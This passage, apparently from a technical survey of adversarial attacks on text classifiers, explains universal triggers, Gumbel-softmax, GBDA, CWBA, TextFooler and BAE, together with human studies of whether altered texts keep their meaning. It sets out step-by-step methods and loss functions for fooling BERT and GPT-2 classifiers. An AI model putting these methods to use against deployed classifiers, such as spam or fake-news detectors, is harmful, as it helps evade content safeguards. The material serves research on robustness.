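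A model should use some of these words. Joshi and colleagues distinguish words that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from words that are necessary but not sufficient. A reader needs the "not" in a hypothesis to judge it, but should not answer "contradiction" just because it is there. A trigger tests for this mistake only if adding it leaves the correct label unchanged.

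Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, measured how much this condition matters for a fact-checking model. They searched for words that would make the model label supported claims as refuted. On average, the ten best words lowered its F1 score (out of 1) from 0.938 to 0.060. When the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, F1 fell only to 0.702. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from claims that the trigger had made false, although the requirement also left fewer words to choose from.

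PMI explains some triggers poorly. "Adoptive" pushes predictions towards neutral, but its PMI ranks in the 27th percentile. The model may treat it like "siblings" and "brothers", two other neutral triggers that rank above the 99th, because their embeddings are similar. This is only a guess, and "conspicuous" has no obviously similar words on the list.

Triggers also fail to reveal weak cues that occur very often. Gardner and colleagues detect these with a standard test statistic:

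z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is 1/3. The word from the PMI example has a z of 20.8. A word that occurs 100,000 times and has one label in 36% of those occurrences has a PMI of only 0.08 but a z of 17.9. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label.

Such words still influence models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words with the highest z raised the model's probability for that label by 7.9 to 14.7 points more than the 50 with the lowest z, which is too little for most of these words to work as triggers. A trigger search can therefore find extreme cues that nobody thought to look for, but it does not give a full list of a model's shortcuts.

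### Data or model

The cues depend on how people write the sentences. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set written by experts and one by lay workers. In the lay set, the three words with the highest PMI for contradiction were all negations, while in the expert set only one of the top three was. Models given only the hypothesis scored up to 14% lower on the expert set.

But the same data can affect two models differently. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI and kept ten that reliably predicted a label. They edited sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer, and tested whether the classifier became less confident in the associated label. BERT depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The contradiction cues that misled BERT did not affect RoBERTa. Both models had trained on MNLI,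 so training on data with these artifacts does not always make a model rely on them.

The same method found no pattern that the sentiment classifiers depended on. Wallace and colleagues also do not attribute the success of "zoning tapping fiennes" to a dataset artifact, so the SNLI result may not apply to sentiment triggers.

### Artifacts in recent work

Models trained on SNLI still learn the old cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction, with an average confidence of 0.84. Using language models instead of crowd workers to write the hypotheses does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often guess the label from machine-written hypotheses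 alone.

Some newer datasets appear to have fewer artifacts. On the standard part of *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures, Google's Gemma-3-27B had an F1 score of 87.16% when given both sentences and 23.59% when given only the hypothesis. Random guessing would give about 33%. The low hypothesis-only score is limited evidence, because a model can exploit a dataset's cues only if it has had a chance to learn them, for example by training on other hypotheses from the same dataset.

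Reliance on dataset artifacts is harder to diagnose in large language models because their training data may include the test questions. A model that answers correctly without the premise could be using a cue in the hypothesis, or it could have memorised the answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) separates the two by testing models on newly written items that cannot be in their training data.

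## 2018 to 2022: Gumbel-softmax and attacks that optimise token probabilities

HotFlip and the trigger searches replace tokens one at a time, using the gradient to estimate which replacement to try. Another family of attacks gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and optimises all the probabilities together by gradient descent. Probabilities are real numbers, so an attacker can change them in small steps, as with the pixels of an image. The attacker then samples tokens from the optimised probabilities.

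The attacker wants token probabilities whose samples mislead the classifier, and needs to know how the loss changes when one probability rises slightly. Because the tokens are sampled, a slight rise almost always leaves the chosen token unchanged, but occasionally replaces it with a completely different one. The loss stays flat and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

### Random draws that gradients can pass through

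Two groups published the same solution in 2016. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, gave it the name that attackers now use, while Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, named it after the words "continuous" and "discrete". Neither group was attacking anything. They wanted to train networks with discrete internal variables, and both started from the Gumbel-max trick, an older recipe for drawing a token at random:

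1. Give each token j a logit θⱼ, a score that softmax turns into a probability.
2. For each token, draw a number uⱼ at random between 0 and 1 and compute the noise gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ).
3. Pick the token with the largest θⱼ + gⱼ.

Choosing the token with the largest sum of θⱼ and noise picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. This works because −log uⱼ behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Adding θⱼ to the noise has the same effect as dividing that waiting time by exp(θⱼ), which makes the event exp(θⱼ) times as frequent. The token with the largest sum is the one whose event happens first. Each token's chance of being first is its event's frequency divided by the total of all the frequencies, which is the softmax formula.

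Suppose an attacker considers three tokens for the middle of "a good film": "good", "dull" and "fine", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the random numbers are about 0.40, 0.80 and 0.26, the noise is 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the logits gives 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the draw gives "dull" although "good" was more likely.

All the randomness is now in the noise, which does not depend on the logits. But picking the largest sum still gives no usable gradient. As Maddison and colleagues point out, its derivative is 0 everywhere except at a tie, where it is undefined. The relaxation therefore replaces the pick with a softmax over the noisy sums:

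yⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Here T is the temperature, and the result is a vector of token weights that add up to 1.

| | good | dull | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Weight at T = 1 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Weight at T = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The toy classifier from the earlier sections receives the average of the three embeddings, weighted by these numbers. At T = 1 the average is (0.38, 0.84), and the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.28. At T = 0.1 the probability is 0.05, almost the same as for the real text "a dull film".

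"Dull" has the largest weight at both temperatures because dividing all the sums by the same number does not change their order. Maddison and colleagues prove that rounding a relaxed sample to the token with the largest weight selects each token with exactly its original probability, at any temperature.

### Choosing the temperature

A low temperature brings the samples close to real tokens but makes the gradients erratic. The slope of a token's weight with respect to its own logit is yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)/T. For "dull" this is 0.24 at T = 1 and 0.18 at T = 0.1, but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ at T = 0.01. If the noise had left "good" and "dull" tied, the slope at T = 0.01 would be 25. At very low temperatures, most samples therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while a few near-ties contribute very large values. At T = 10 the gradients are steady, but the weights are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28, close to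 an even mixture of all three words.

Jang and colleagues usually started at a high temperature and lowered it during training, but not to zero. For one task they kept it at 1 throughout. They also describe a "straight-through" version, which rounds the blend to a real token before giving it to the network, but computes the gradient as if the network had received the blend.

The score-function method, also known as REINFORCE, avoids the relaxation. It draws real tokens, measures the loss and raises the probability of the draws that did well. Its gradient estimates are correct on average and do not require the model's gradients, but they are very noisy. Jang and colleagues note that the noise grows with the number of options, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands. In one of their tests, a network with discrete internal variables had to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the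 upper half. Training with the score-function method reached a loss of 73.1, compared with 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax. Gumbel-softmax gives steadier gradients, but they have a systematic error because they are computed from the loss on blends of tokens rather than real tokens.

### Training a network to propose edits

In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the relaxation to train networks that attack text classifiers. They wanted a substitute that took less computation than their own Greedy Attack, which needs no gradients. The Greedy Attack blanks out each token in turn to find the k most important positions, then tries every candidate replacement at each one. Their film reviews averaged 326 words, and they used the 500 most frequent words as candidates. Changing two words therefore takes about 326 + 2 × 500 = 1,326 runs of the classifier per review.

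The Gumbel Attack trains two networks before the attack, one to choose which positions to edit and one to choose the replacement words. The first network assigns each position in a text a probability of being edited. During training, the program draws k relaxed samples of positions and blends a blank token into the text at each position in proportion to its sampled weight. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the network, which learns to choose positions where a blank changes the prediction. The second network learns to choose among candidate words in the same way, using a weighted mix of their embeddings in place of a real word.

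After training, the attacker uses only these two networks and takes the k highest-ranked positions and the top candidate for each, without running the classifier. Even with training time included, this was the fastest of the methods Yang and colleagues compared.

The Gumbel Attack was also much weaker than the greedy search it replaced. With two words changed per film review, the classifier's accuracy fell by 75% under the Greedy Attack and by 25% under the Gumbel Attack. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, the trained networks did worse than a simple method that picks the words with the largest gradients and replaces them by Papernot's sign-matching rule. For the film reviews, the researchers first had to train the word-choosing network on results from the greedy search for 1,000 reviews, because the gradients of the relaxed objective alone were too noisy with so little data.

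When Yang and colleagues tried the altered film reviews on other classifiers, the Gumbel Attack kept about the same success rate, even against a model of a different type, while the Greedy Attack succeeded less often. The Gumbel Attack's networks, trained on thousands of reviews, may learn edits that work on many models, whereas the Greedy Attack searches on a single review and can exploit a quirk of one model.

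Neither attack restricted replacement words by meaning. In one review, the Greedy Attack changed "a rather less than subtle allusion" to "a rather less than worst allusion". Crowd workers still classified most of the altered reviews correctly, but their accuracy was 10.5% lower for the Greedy Attack and 7.5% lower for the Gumbel Attack.

### GBDA: a table of probabilities for each text

Guo and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021 and optimised each text from scratch. Their method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), targets transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2. It trains no attacking network. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V, it sets up a matrix Θ with n rows and V columns, which holds one logit for every token at every position. The attack then runs as follows:

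1. Set every logit to 0, except that the original token at each position starts at C, which is 12 or 15.
2. Draw ten relaxed samples. Each one is a blended version of the whole text.
3. Run the classifier on the blends and compute a loss that combines misclassification with penalties for unnatural text and changed meaning.
4. Use the gradient to adjust Θ, and go back to step 2 until 100 steps are complete.
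5. Draw real texts from the final probabilities, up to 100 of them, and stop at the first one that the classifier gets wrong.

The starting value C sets how firmly the original text holds its place. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so the original token begins with a probability of

exp(C) / (exp(C) + 30,521)

This is 0.84 for C = 12 and 0.99 for C = 15. In a news item of 43 tokens, a draw from the starting probabilities would on average replace about seven tokens at random for C = 12, but fewer than one for C = 15. The optimiser has to find tokens that mislead the classifier and also keep the rest of the text unchanged.

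Guo and colleagues adjust Θ with Adam, a standard version of gradient descent that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. At their setting, a logit moves by at most roughly 0.3 per step, so a replacement token that starts 12 below the original can overtake it in about 20 steps if the replacement's logit rises while the original's falls.

For the misclassification part, they use the margin loss:

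max(φ(y) − max over k ≠ y of φ(k) + κ, 0)

where φ(y) is the classifier's raw score for the correct class, φ(k) its score for another class, and κ the margin that the attacker wants. If a news item scores 4 for World, its correct class, and at most 1 for any other class, then with κ = 5 the loss is 4 − 1 + 5 = 8. It reaches zero when a wrong class leads by 5. Unlike the negative of cross-entropy, this loss does not reward the attacker for making an already wrong prediction even more extreme, so the remaining steps can go into reducing the penalties. The margin also leaves some slack for the switch from blends to real tokens.

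The fluency penalty comes from a language model that predicts each token from those before it. For an ordinary text, the penalty is the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the token. For a blend, each term in the sum is the average of −log p over the possible tokens, weighted by the token weights. The language model must share the classifier's vocabulary because both take the same weights as input. BERT does not predict text from left to right, so Guo and colleagues trained a model that does, using BERT's vocabulary.

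Without this penalty, the attack on a news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union produced "accessrage negotiations" and "Thecom Commission". With the penalty, it produced "the eurozone Union" and "accession talks with Barcelona", which are close to English but change what the item reports. These examples don't show whether such texts keep their original label.

The similarity penalty uses BERTScore, a measure that compares two texts through contextual embeddings, which represent each token as it is used in its sentence. For each original token, it finds the most similar token in the new text, then averages these similarities with more weight on rare words:

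R = Σᵢ wᵢ · maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

where vᵢ and v′ⱼ are the contextual embeddings of the original and new tokens, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The penalty is 1 − R. As an invented example, let the three words of "a good film" have weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. If a replacement for "good" has a similarity of 0.8 to it and the other words still match perfectly, then R is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1.

The full objective is the average over the relaxed samples of

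margin loss + λ₁ · fluency penalty + λ₂ · (1 − R)

Guo and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and chose λ₂ between 20 and 200, so the penalty for the example swap would be between 2 and 20. Earlier word-swap attacks had to filter candidates to enforce similarity. This method can include any condition with a gradient in the sum, which is probably its main practical advantage.

### Accuracy under the white-box attack

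Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. The table shows accuracy before and after the attacks. Yelp is a collection of customer reviews, and XLM is a transformer, pretrained here on English and German.

| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| AG News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
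| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

On MNLI, accuracy under attack was between 1.3% and 13.5%, depending on the model and the setting.

Allowing 100 draws per text makes it easier for the attack to succeed. Even if only 3% of the draws for a text fool the classifier, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 100 will. In practice the attack rarely seems to need so many. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) compared their own attack with GBDA in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. For GBDA on AG News, they reported an average of 5.8 queries per text and an accuracy of 3.5%, close to the original result. That count evidently leaves out the optimisation, which alone takes 100 forward and backward passes.

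The main results include no control that samples from the starting probabilities without optimising them. With C = 12, each sample would contain several random words, and some of 100 samples would presumably fool the classifier by chance.

### Transfer from GPT-2, and the black-box attacks it competed with

The attacker can sample any number of texts from the final probabilities and send them to a model other than the one used for the optimisation. Guo and colleagues optimised Θ on GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 samples per input text on BERT. They compared the results with three black-box attacks that work directly on the target model.

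*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which ranks words by how much the model's confidence falls when each is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech and rejects those that, according to a separate model, change the sentence's meaning too much. If a remaining synonym changes the prediction, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

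A synonym for a word may not fit the sentence it appears in. For example, a synonym list might offer "broke" for "poor" in "the restaurant service was poor" (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). Their attack, *BAE*, hides the word and uses BERT's masked language model to fill the gap with something that suits the context. The model may well replace "bad" with "good", so BAE also needs a similarity filter. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) developed the same idea, using BERT to attack classifiers built on BERT.

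All three attacks need the target's confidence scores, because they choose edits by how much the scores move. The transfer attack needs only the predicted label, which tells the attacker when to stop. On AG News, the figures for BERT are:

| Attack | Needed from BERT | Accuracy under attack | Queries per text | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, from GPT-2 | label | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
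| BERT-Attack | scores | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | scores | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | scores | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

Similarity here is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole texts. The gap in queries was larger on IMDB, where GBDA used 116, BERT-Attack 454 and TextFooler 1,134. But on MNLI, BERT-Attack mostly needed fewer queries than GBDA. BAE kept the texts closest to the originals on both AG News and IMDB, but it left the classifier more accurate.

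The query counts favour GBDA because they leave out the work on GPT-2. Guo and colleagues had trained their GPT-2 model on the target's classification task, so an attacker would need labelled examples of that task and a model to train.

Some of the figures for rival attacks may come from a different BERT model. Guo and colleagues say that they ran all the attacks on the same classifier, which had an accuracy of 95.1% on AG News and 93.0% on IMDB. But Jin and colleagues report the same query counts for TextFooler on these datasets, 357 and 1,134, against a BERT model whose accuracy before the attack was 94.2% and 90.9%. Two exact matches on different models are unlikely to be a coincidence. GBDA's lead of two to four points on AG News is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, but the gap in query counts on AG News and IMDB is too large to explain this way.

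The token probabilities optimised against GPT-2 also worked against other transformers. On AG News, they lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 7.5% for ALBERT and to 10.7% for RoBERTa. A weaker similarity penalty made the transferred attacks more effective but changed the texts more, so an attacker has to balance success, similarity and the number of queries.

### From a blend to a real text

A blend of tokens can fool a classifier even when none of the tokens would do so alone. For example, suppose a model represents each token by a single number x and predicts the correct class exactly when x² − 1 is positive. Tokens at −2 and 2 both score 3, so the model classifies them correctly. An equal blend of the two lies at 0 and scores −1, so the model misclassifies it. An optimiser that evaluates only blends might settle on this one, although neither real token fools the model.

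GBDA deals with this by drawing sequences of real tokens at the end and testing them. If every draw fails, the attack fails, however low the loss on the blends was. Gaiński and Bałazy later showed how much the final conversion to real tokens matters by rounding one position at a time and re-optimising the others, as described earlier.

Starting closer to real tokens narrows the gap but weakens the gradient. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, had this problem when they used blended tokens to measure how easily paraphrases could change the output of FinBERT, a financial sentiment classifier. They first gave each original token a logit of 20, which put the blend so close to a one-hot vector that the derivatives of the softmax were "vanishingly small". For one experiment they lowered the logit to 10, which left less than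 half of the weight on the original token.

The following figures come from the softmax formula for a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, without noise and at T = 1. The slope is the derivative of the original token's probability with respect to its own logit.

| Starting logit | Probability of original token | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 |

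GBDA's values of 12 and 15 lie between the extremes. Its Gumbel noise also helps because it sometimes raises another token's score close to the original's, where the slope is larger. Adam can scale up small gradients, but this also magnifies any noise in them.

Even at the softer setting, the straight-line estimate held only for small shifts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found that FinBERT's actual response levelled off while the estimate kept rising. They attribute this to blending, because an average of token embeddings cannot leave the region those embeddings enclose. In a separate test with real paraphrases, their straight-line model predicted that about 97% of the sentences were open to attack at the largest budget, but searching up to 40 paraphrases per sentence changed the classifier's prediction for only 39%. That gap reflects both the straight-line model's error and the small number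 of paraphrases.

As with universal triggers, the classifier may split the text into different tokens from those the attack chose. For example, GBDA might build "juicy" from "jui" and "cy", while the classifier splits it into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and that most altered texts still fooled the model after being re-tokenised. They measured all their accuracy figures on re-tokenised text. An attacker can also keep sampling texts until one splits into the tokens the attack chose.

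The matrix has one row per position, so GBDA can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. Results from BAE suggest that this makes the attack weaker. On short film reviews, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1% with replacements alone, and to 20.3% when it could choose between replacing and inserting at each position. For 24.3% of the reviews, the attack succeeded only if it could insert words. *TextGrad* (2022), a later gradient-based attack, still left insertions and deletions to future work.

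The matrix is also far larger than the task requires. A text of 43 tokens has about 1.3 million logits, even though most successful attacks change only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes about 20 seconds per text, similar to BERT-Attack, because it takes fewer but slower steps. *TextGrad* nevertheless lists heavy computation as a weakness of GBDA.

### Misspellings built from word pieces

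GBDA swaps whole tokens, which are often whole words. Misspellings disturb a reader less than swapped words, but HotFlip's character version does not work on models such as BERT. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by swapping the pieces inside a word. Replacing a middle piece can have the same effect as changing, inserting, deleting or exchanging letters.

Their attack, CWBA, first ranks the words of a text by the size of their gradients. It then splits each chosen word into at least three pieces, although BERT normally keeps common words whole. It makes the first and last pieces as long as possible, keeps them fixed, and optimises only the pieces between them. BERT splits misspelled words in a similar way. For example, it keeps "boston" as one token but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on".

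The middle pieces go through a Gumbel-softmax with a temperature of 1 and a margin loss, much as in GBDA. Liu and colleagues also compute the margin loss on a rounded version of each sample, which gives all the weight to the piece that had the most. The optimisation therefore favours blends that still work as real text, which addresses the gap during optimisation instead of leaving it to the final draws.

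Two penalties keep the new spelling close to the old one. For the visual penalty, the researchers rendered every piece in Helvetica and used an image-recognition network to turn each image into a vector, so replacing "ll" with "11" adds little to the penalty. The other penalty grows with the difference in length. The attack begins with two words and adds more until it succeeds or reaches 15.

In one AG News item, the edits included changing "economy" to "econ0my", and BERT's classification changed from Business to Sci/Tech. Over 1,000 items, CWBA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%. In the same comparison, GBDA lowered it almost as far, to 3.5%, but its edits averaged 76.3 characters per item, against 17.3 for CWBA. DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that also misspells words, lowered accuracy only to 23.7% and needed 319 queries, compared with 6.1 for CWBA.

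Much of the attack's strength comes from choosing the right words, since BERT kept an accuracy of 54.2% when the words were chosen at random. The two penalties weaken the attack only slightly. Dropping both lowered the accuracy from 3.2% to 2.4%, but more than doubled the number of changed characters.

BERT split 31.2% of CWBA's misspelled words into pieces other than those the attack had chosen. This mismatch was far less common in GBDA's texts. Most of these words still fooled BERT, but the mismatch caused 35% of CWBA's failed attacks, and poor optimisation caused the rest. CWBA is also limited to misspellings whose pieces are in the vocabulary.

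Although the edits were small, three human judges identified 93.4% of the altered words in AG News texts and could correct 82.4% of them. Their accuracy in naming the topic fell from 90.3% on the original texts to 80.8% on the altered ones. The edits misled people far less often than they misled BERT.

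## 2020 to 2026: do the altered texts keep their meaning and read naturally?

Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the classifier changes its answer. But the new answer is an error only if the correct answer is still the same, which an attack program can't reliably check. From 2020 onwards, several groups showed altered texts to human readers. Many word swaps had changed the meaning, and readers were often suspicious of the texts.

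### What different users need

An altered text may have to meet three requirements: its correct label stays the same, it reads naturally, and the change goes unnoticed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) make a similar division and point out that a change can preserve a text's meaning but still alter its correct label. For example, changing "why" to "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

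A spammer needs a message that passes the filter and still works on the person who reads it. A phishing email in odd English may pass the filter but not fool its reader. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, give the example of a fake news story that escaped a detector after word changes, but now mentioned a "Donald Hobo". The spammer doesn't need to preserve the original wording or every detail, though. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated documents and tolerate visible changes as long as they can follow the text.

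When measuring a classifier's error rate, it matters most that the edits preserve each text's correct label, because otherwise a right answer may be counted as a mistake. Natural wording matters if the error rate is meant to predict errors on text that people actually write. Whether a reader would notice the edit usually doesn't matter.

A researcher who studies what a model has learned can use gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes". Even a word that changes the correct label can be informative, as "nobody" was about SNLI, as long as the researcher does not count every changed prediction as an error.

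### Two swaps by GBDA

GBDA optimises a table of token probabilities for each text and penalises changes in meaning. Guo and colleagues say that its edits preserve most of the original meaning, and they show three successful attacks on MNLI pairs. In two of these, a single swap changed the prediction from contradiction to entailment, but it is doubtful that contradiction was still the correct label after the swap.

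The first pair has the premise "You're the Desert Ghost". GBDA changed the hypothesis from "You're a living desert camel" to "You're a living desert animal". The new hypothesis claims less, since not every animal is a camel, so a premise that rules out the old one need not rule out the new one. The new hypothesis is true if the Desert Ghost is a horse, but most readers would call it false if the Desert Ghost is a person. The premise doesn't settle this, so "neutral" is probably the best label. In that case, the old label and the classifier's answer, entailment with 51% confidence, would both be wrong.

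In the second pair, the premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official US limits "where available". The original hypothesis, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", contradicts this. Replacing "no" with "varying" removes the negation and leaves a clumsy sentence that seems to say such values exist and vary. The premise supports the claim that they exist but leaves open whether they vary. Contradiction is still the correct label for the purposes of the attack, but it no longer fits. A reader could reasonably choose neutral or entailment, which the classifier predicted with 86% confidence.

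One of the AG News examples has a similar problem. In an item on a sales forecast, GBDA changed "PC Market" to "PC Index" and "personal computers" to "personal consumers", and the prediction changed from Science to Business. Business was already a defensible label for the original text, and the edits made it more defensible. A few published examples can't show how common such cases are, and Guo and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered texts.

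### What a similarity score misses

They instead used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that represents a whole text as one vector. In the attacks on BERT, the average cosine similarity between original and altered MNLI texts was 0.87 to 0.93.

An encoder can give two sentences a high similarity score even when their meanings are opposed. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example with the premise that two bearded men sit side by side. Changing the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down" leaves a similarity of 0.93. The classifier correctly switches from entailment to contradiction, but an attack that relies on the score counts the encoder's mistake as a classifier error.

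An attack is likely to trigger such mistakes. It keeps changing words until the classifier's answer changes, and changing the text's meaning is an easy way to do this. If the encoder doesn't detect the change in meaning, the altered text passes.

Length also inflates the score. As a crude model, give each word its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and represent a text by their sum. Replacing one of n different words with a new one then gives

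cosine similarity = (n − 1) / n

whatever the new word means. That is 0.80 for a five-word sentence and 0.995 for a 200-word review. Real encoders are more sensitive to meaning, but Morris notes that a single swap affects their scores less as the text gets longer.

Morris also attacked the similarity measures by replacing at least three words with their opposites while trying to keep the score high. He compared the number of these attacks that succeeded with the number of ordinary synonym attacks that passed each measure. On a scale where 1 is best, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 across nine classifiers, and BERTScore, the measure in GBDA's penalty, scored between 0.29 and 0.59. He calls BERTScore "nearly ineffectual" as a safeguard. BERTScore did better than the encoder in a separate test on altered SNLI sentences, perhaps because it is more sensitive when only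 one or two words change. GBDA's MNLI swaps also change only one or two words, but the penalty still didn't prevent the changes to "camel" and "no".

### Human checks of word swaps

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks with high reported success rates. GeneticAttack repeatedly combines and mutates promising altered texts. Neither attack uses gradients, but both replace words, as GBDA does, so they too can change a text's meaning.

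Human judges rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that the researchers proposed. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When judges saw a mixture of real and TextFooler-altered film reviews, they told them apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

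The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler and used it to attack BERT. They raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected swaps that introduced grammatical errors.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
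|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold mattered most. Removing it raised the attack success rate again, to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than two points.

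The fall of more than 70 points shows that BERT resisted close synonyms far better than the original success rates suggested, although some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict thresholds also reject some harmless swaps. Some of the remaining errors are hard to excuse. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned a negative prediction positive.

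The experiment also casts doubt on comparisons of attacks by their reported success rates. TextFooler had reported a higher rate than GeneticAttack, but its apparent lead came from looser rules. Under identical rules, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise reports that most of the attacks it examined produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the label. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger study in 2023, with 378 participants and nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. In the texts they suspected, they found 45.28% of the changed words without being told how many there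 were.

Participants gave the expected label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts but only 55.4% of BAE's, which is close to guessing. In Guo's comparison, however, BAE had the higher similarity score on Yelp reviews, 0.90 against TextFooler's 0.74. The two studies used different classifiers and texts, so the contrast is only approximate, but it suggests that an attack can score higher on similarity yet preserve the label less well.

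The problem persists in recent attacks. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, compared five black-box attacks that use only the classifier's final label. Ten volunteers gave the original label to between 62.8% and 70.4% of altered short film reviews, depending on the attack. For long reviews the range was 64.4% to 90.6%, and the researchers' own attack scored highest on both. In a separate check on AG News, the language model GPT-4o assigned the original topic to 87.4% of that attack's items but rated only 15.5% as fully understandable.

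### Triggers that resemble English phrases

Universal triggers are often easy for both people and programs to spot. The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" occur 14 times on average in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews, so a simple frequency filter could catch this trigger. Song and colleagues searched for more natural triggers among the phrases that a text generator can produce.

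Their generator is based on an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a vector and a decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. A third network learns to turn random numbers into vectors that resemble those of real sentences. The decoder can then write a phrase from almost any random starting point. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw a vector of random numbers, n₀, and generate a phrase from it.
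2. Put the phrase in front of a batch of reviews and compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the random numbers. A relaxation similar to Gumbel-softmax carries the gradient through the choice of words.
3. Move the numbers in the direction that raises the loss. If they are now more than a distance of 10 from n₀, pull them back to that distance, because the decoder writes poor phrases from unusual vectors.
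4. Repeat for 1,000 steps.

The researchers ran this from 256 starting points. They chose the phrase with the best balance between low classifier accuracy and low GPT-2 loss, a measure of how predictable the phrase is. The table shows accuracy on SST reviews. Without a trigger, accuracy was 89.0% on positive reviews and 82.6% on negative ones. The last column gives the best of 256 phrases that the generator produced without gradient search.

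| Reviews | Natural trigger | Natural trigger | Wallace's search, same length | Random generated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | but neither the | 43.0% | 18.9% | 54.5% |
| Positive | the accident forced the empty windows shut down | 27.0% | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| Negative | combined energy efficiency | 20.0% | 9.1% | 66.8% |
| Negative | will deliver a deeply affected children from parents | 8.6% | 2.9% | 39.7% |

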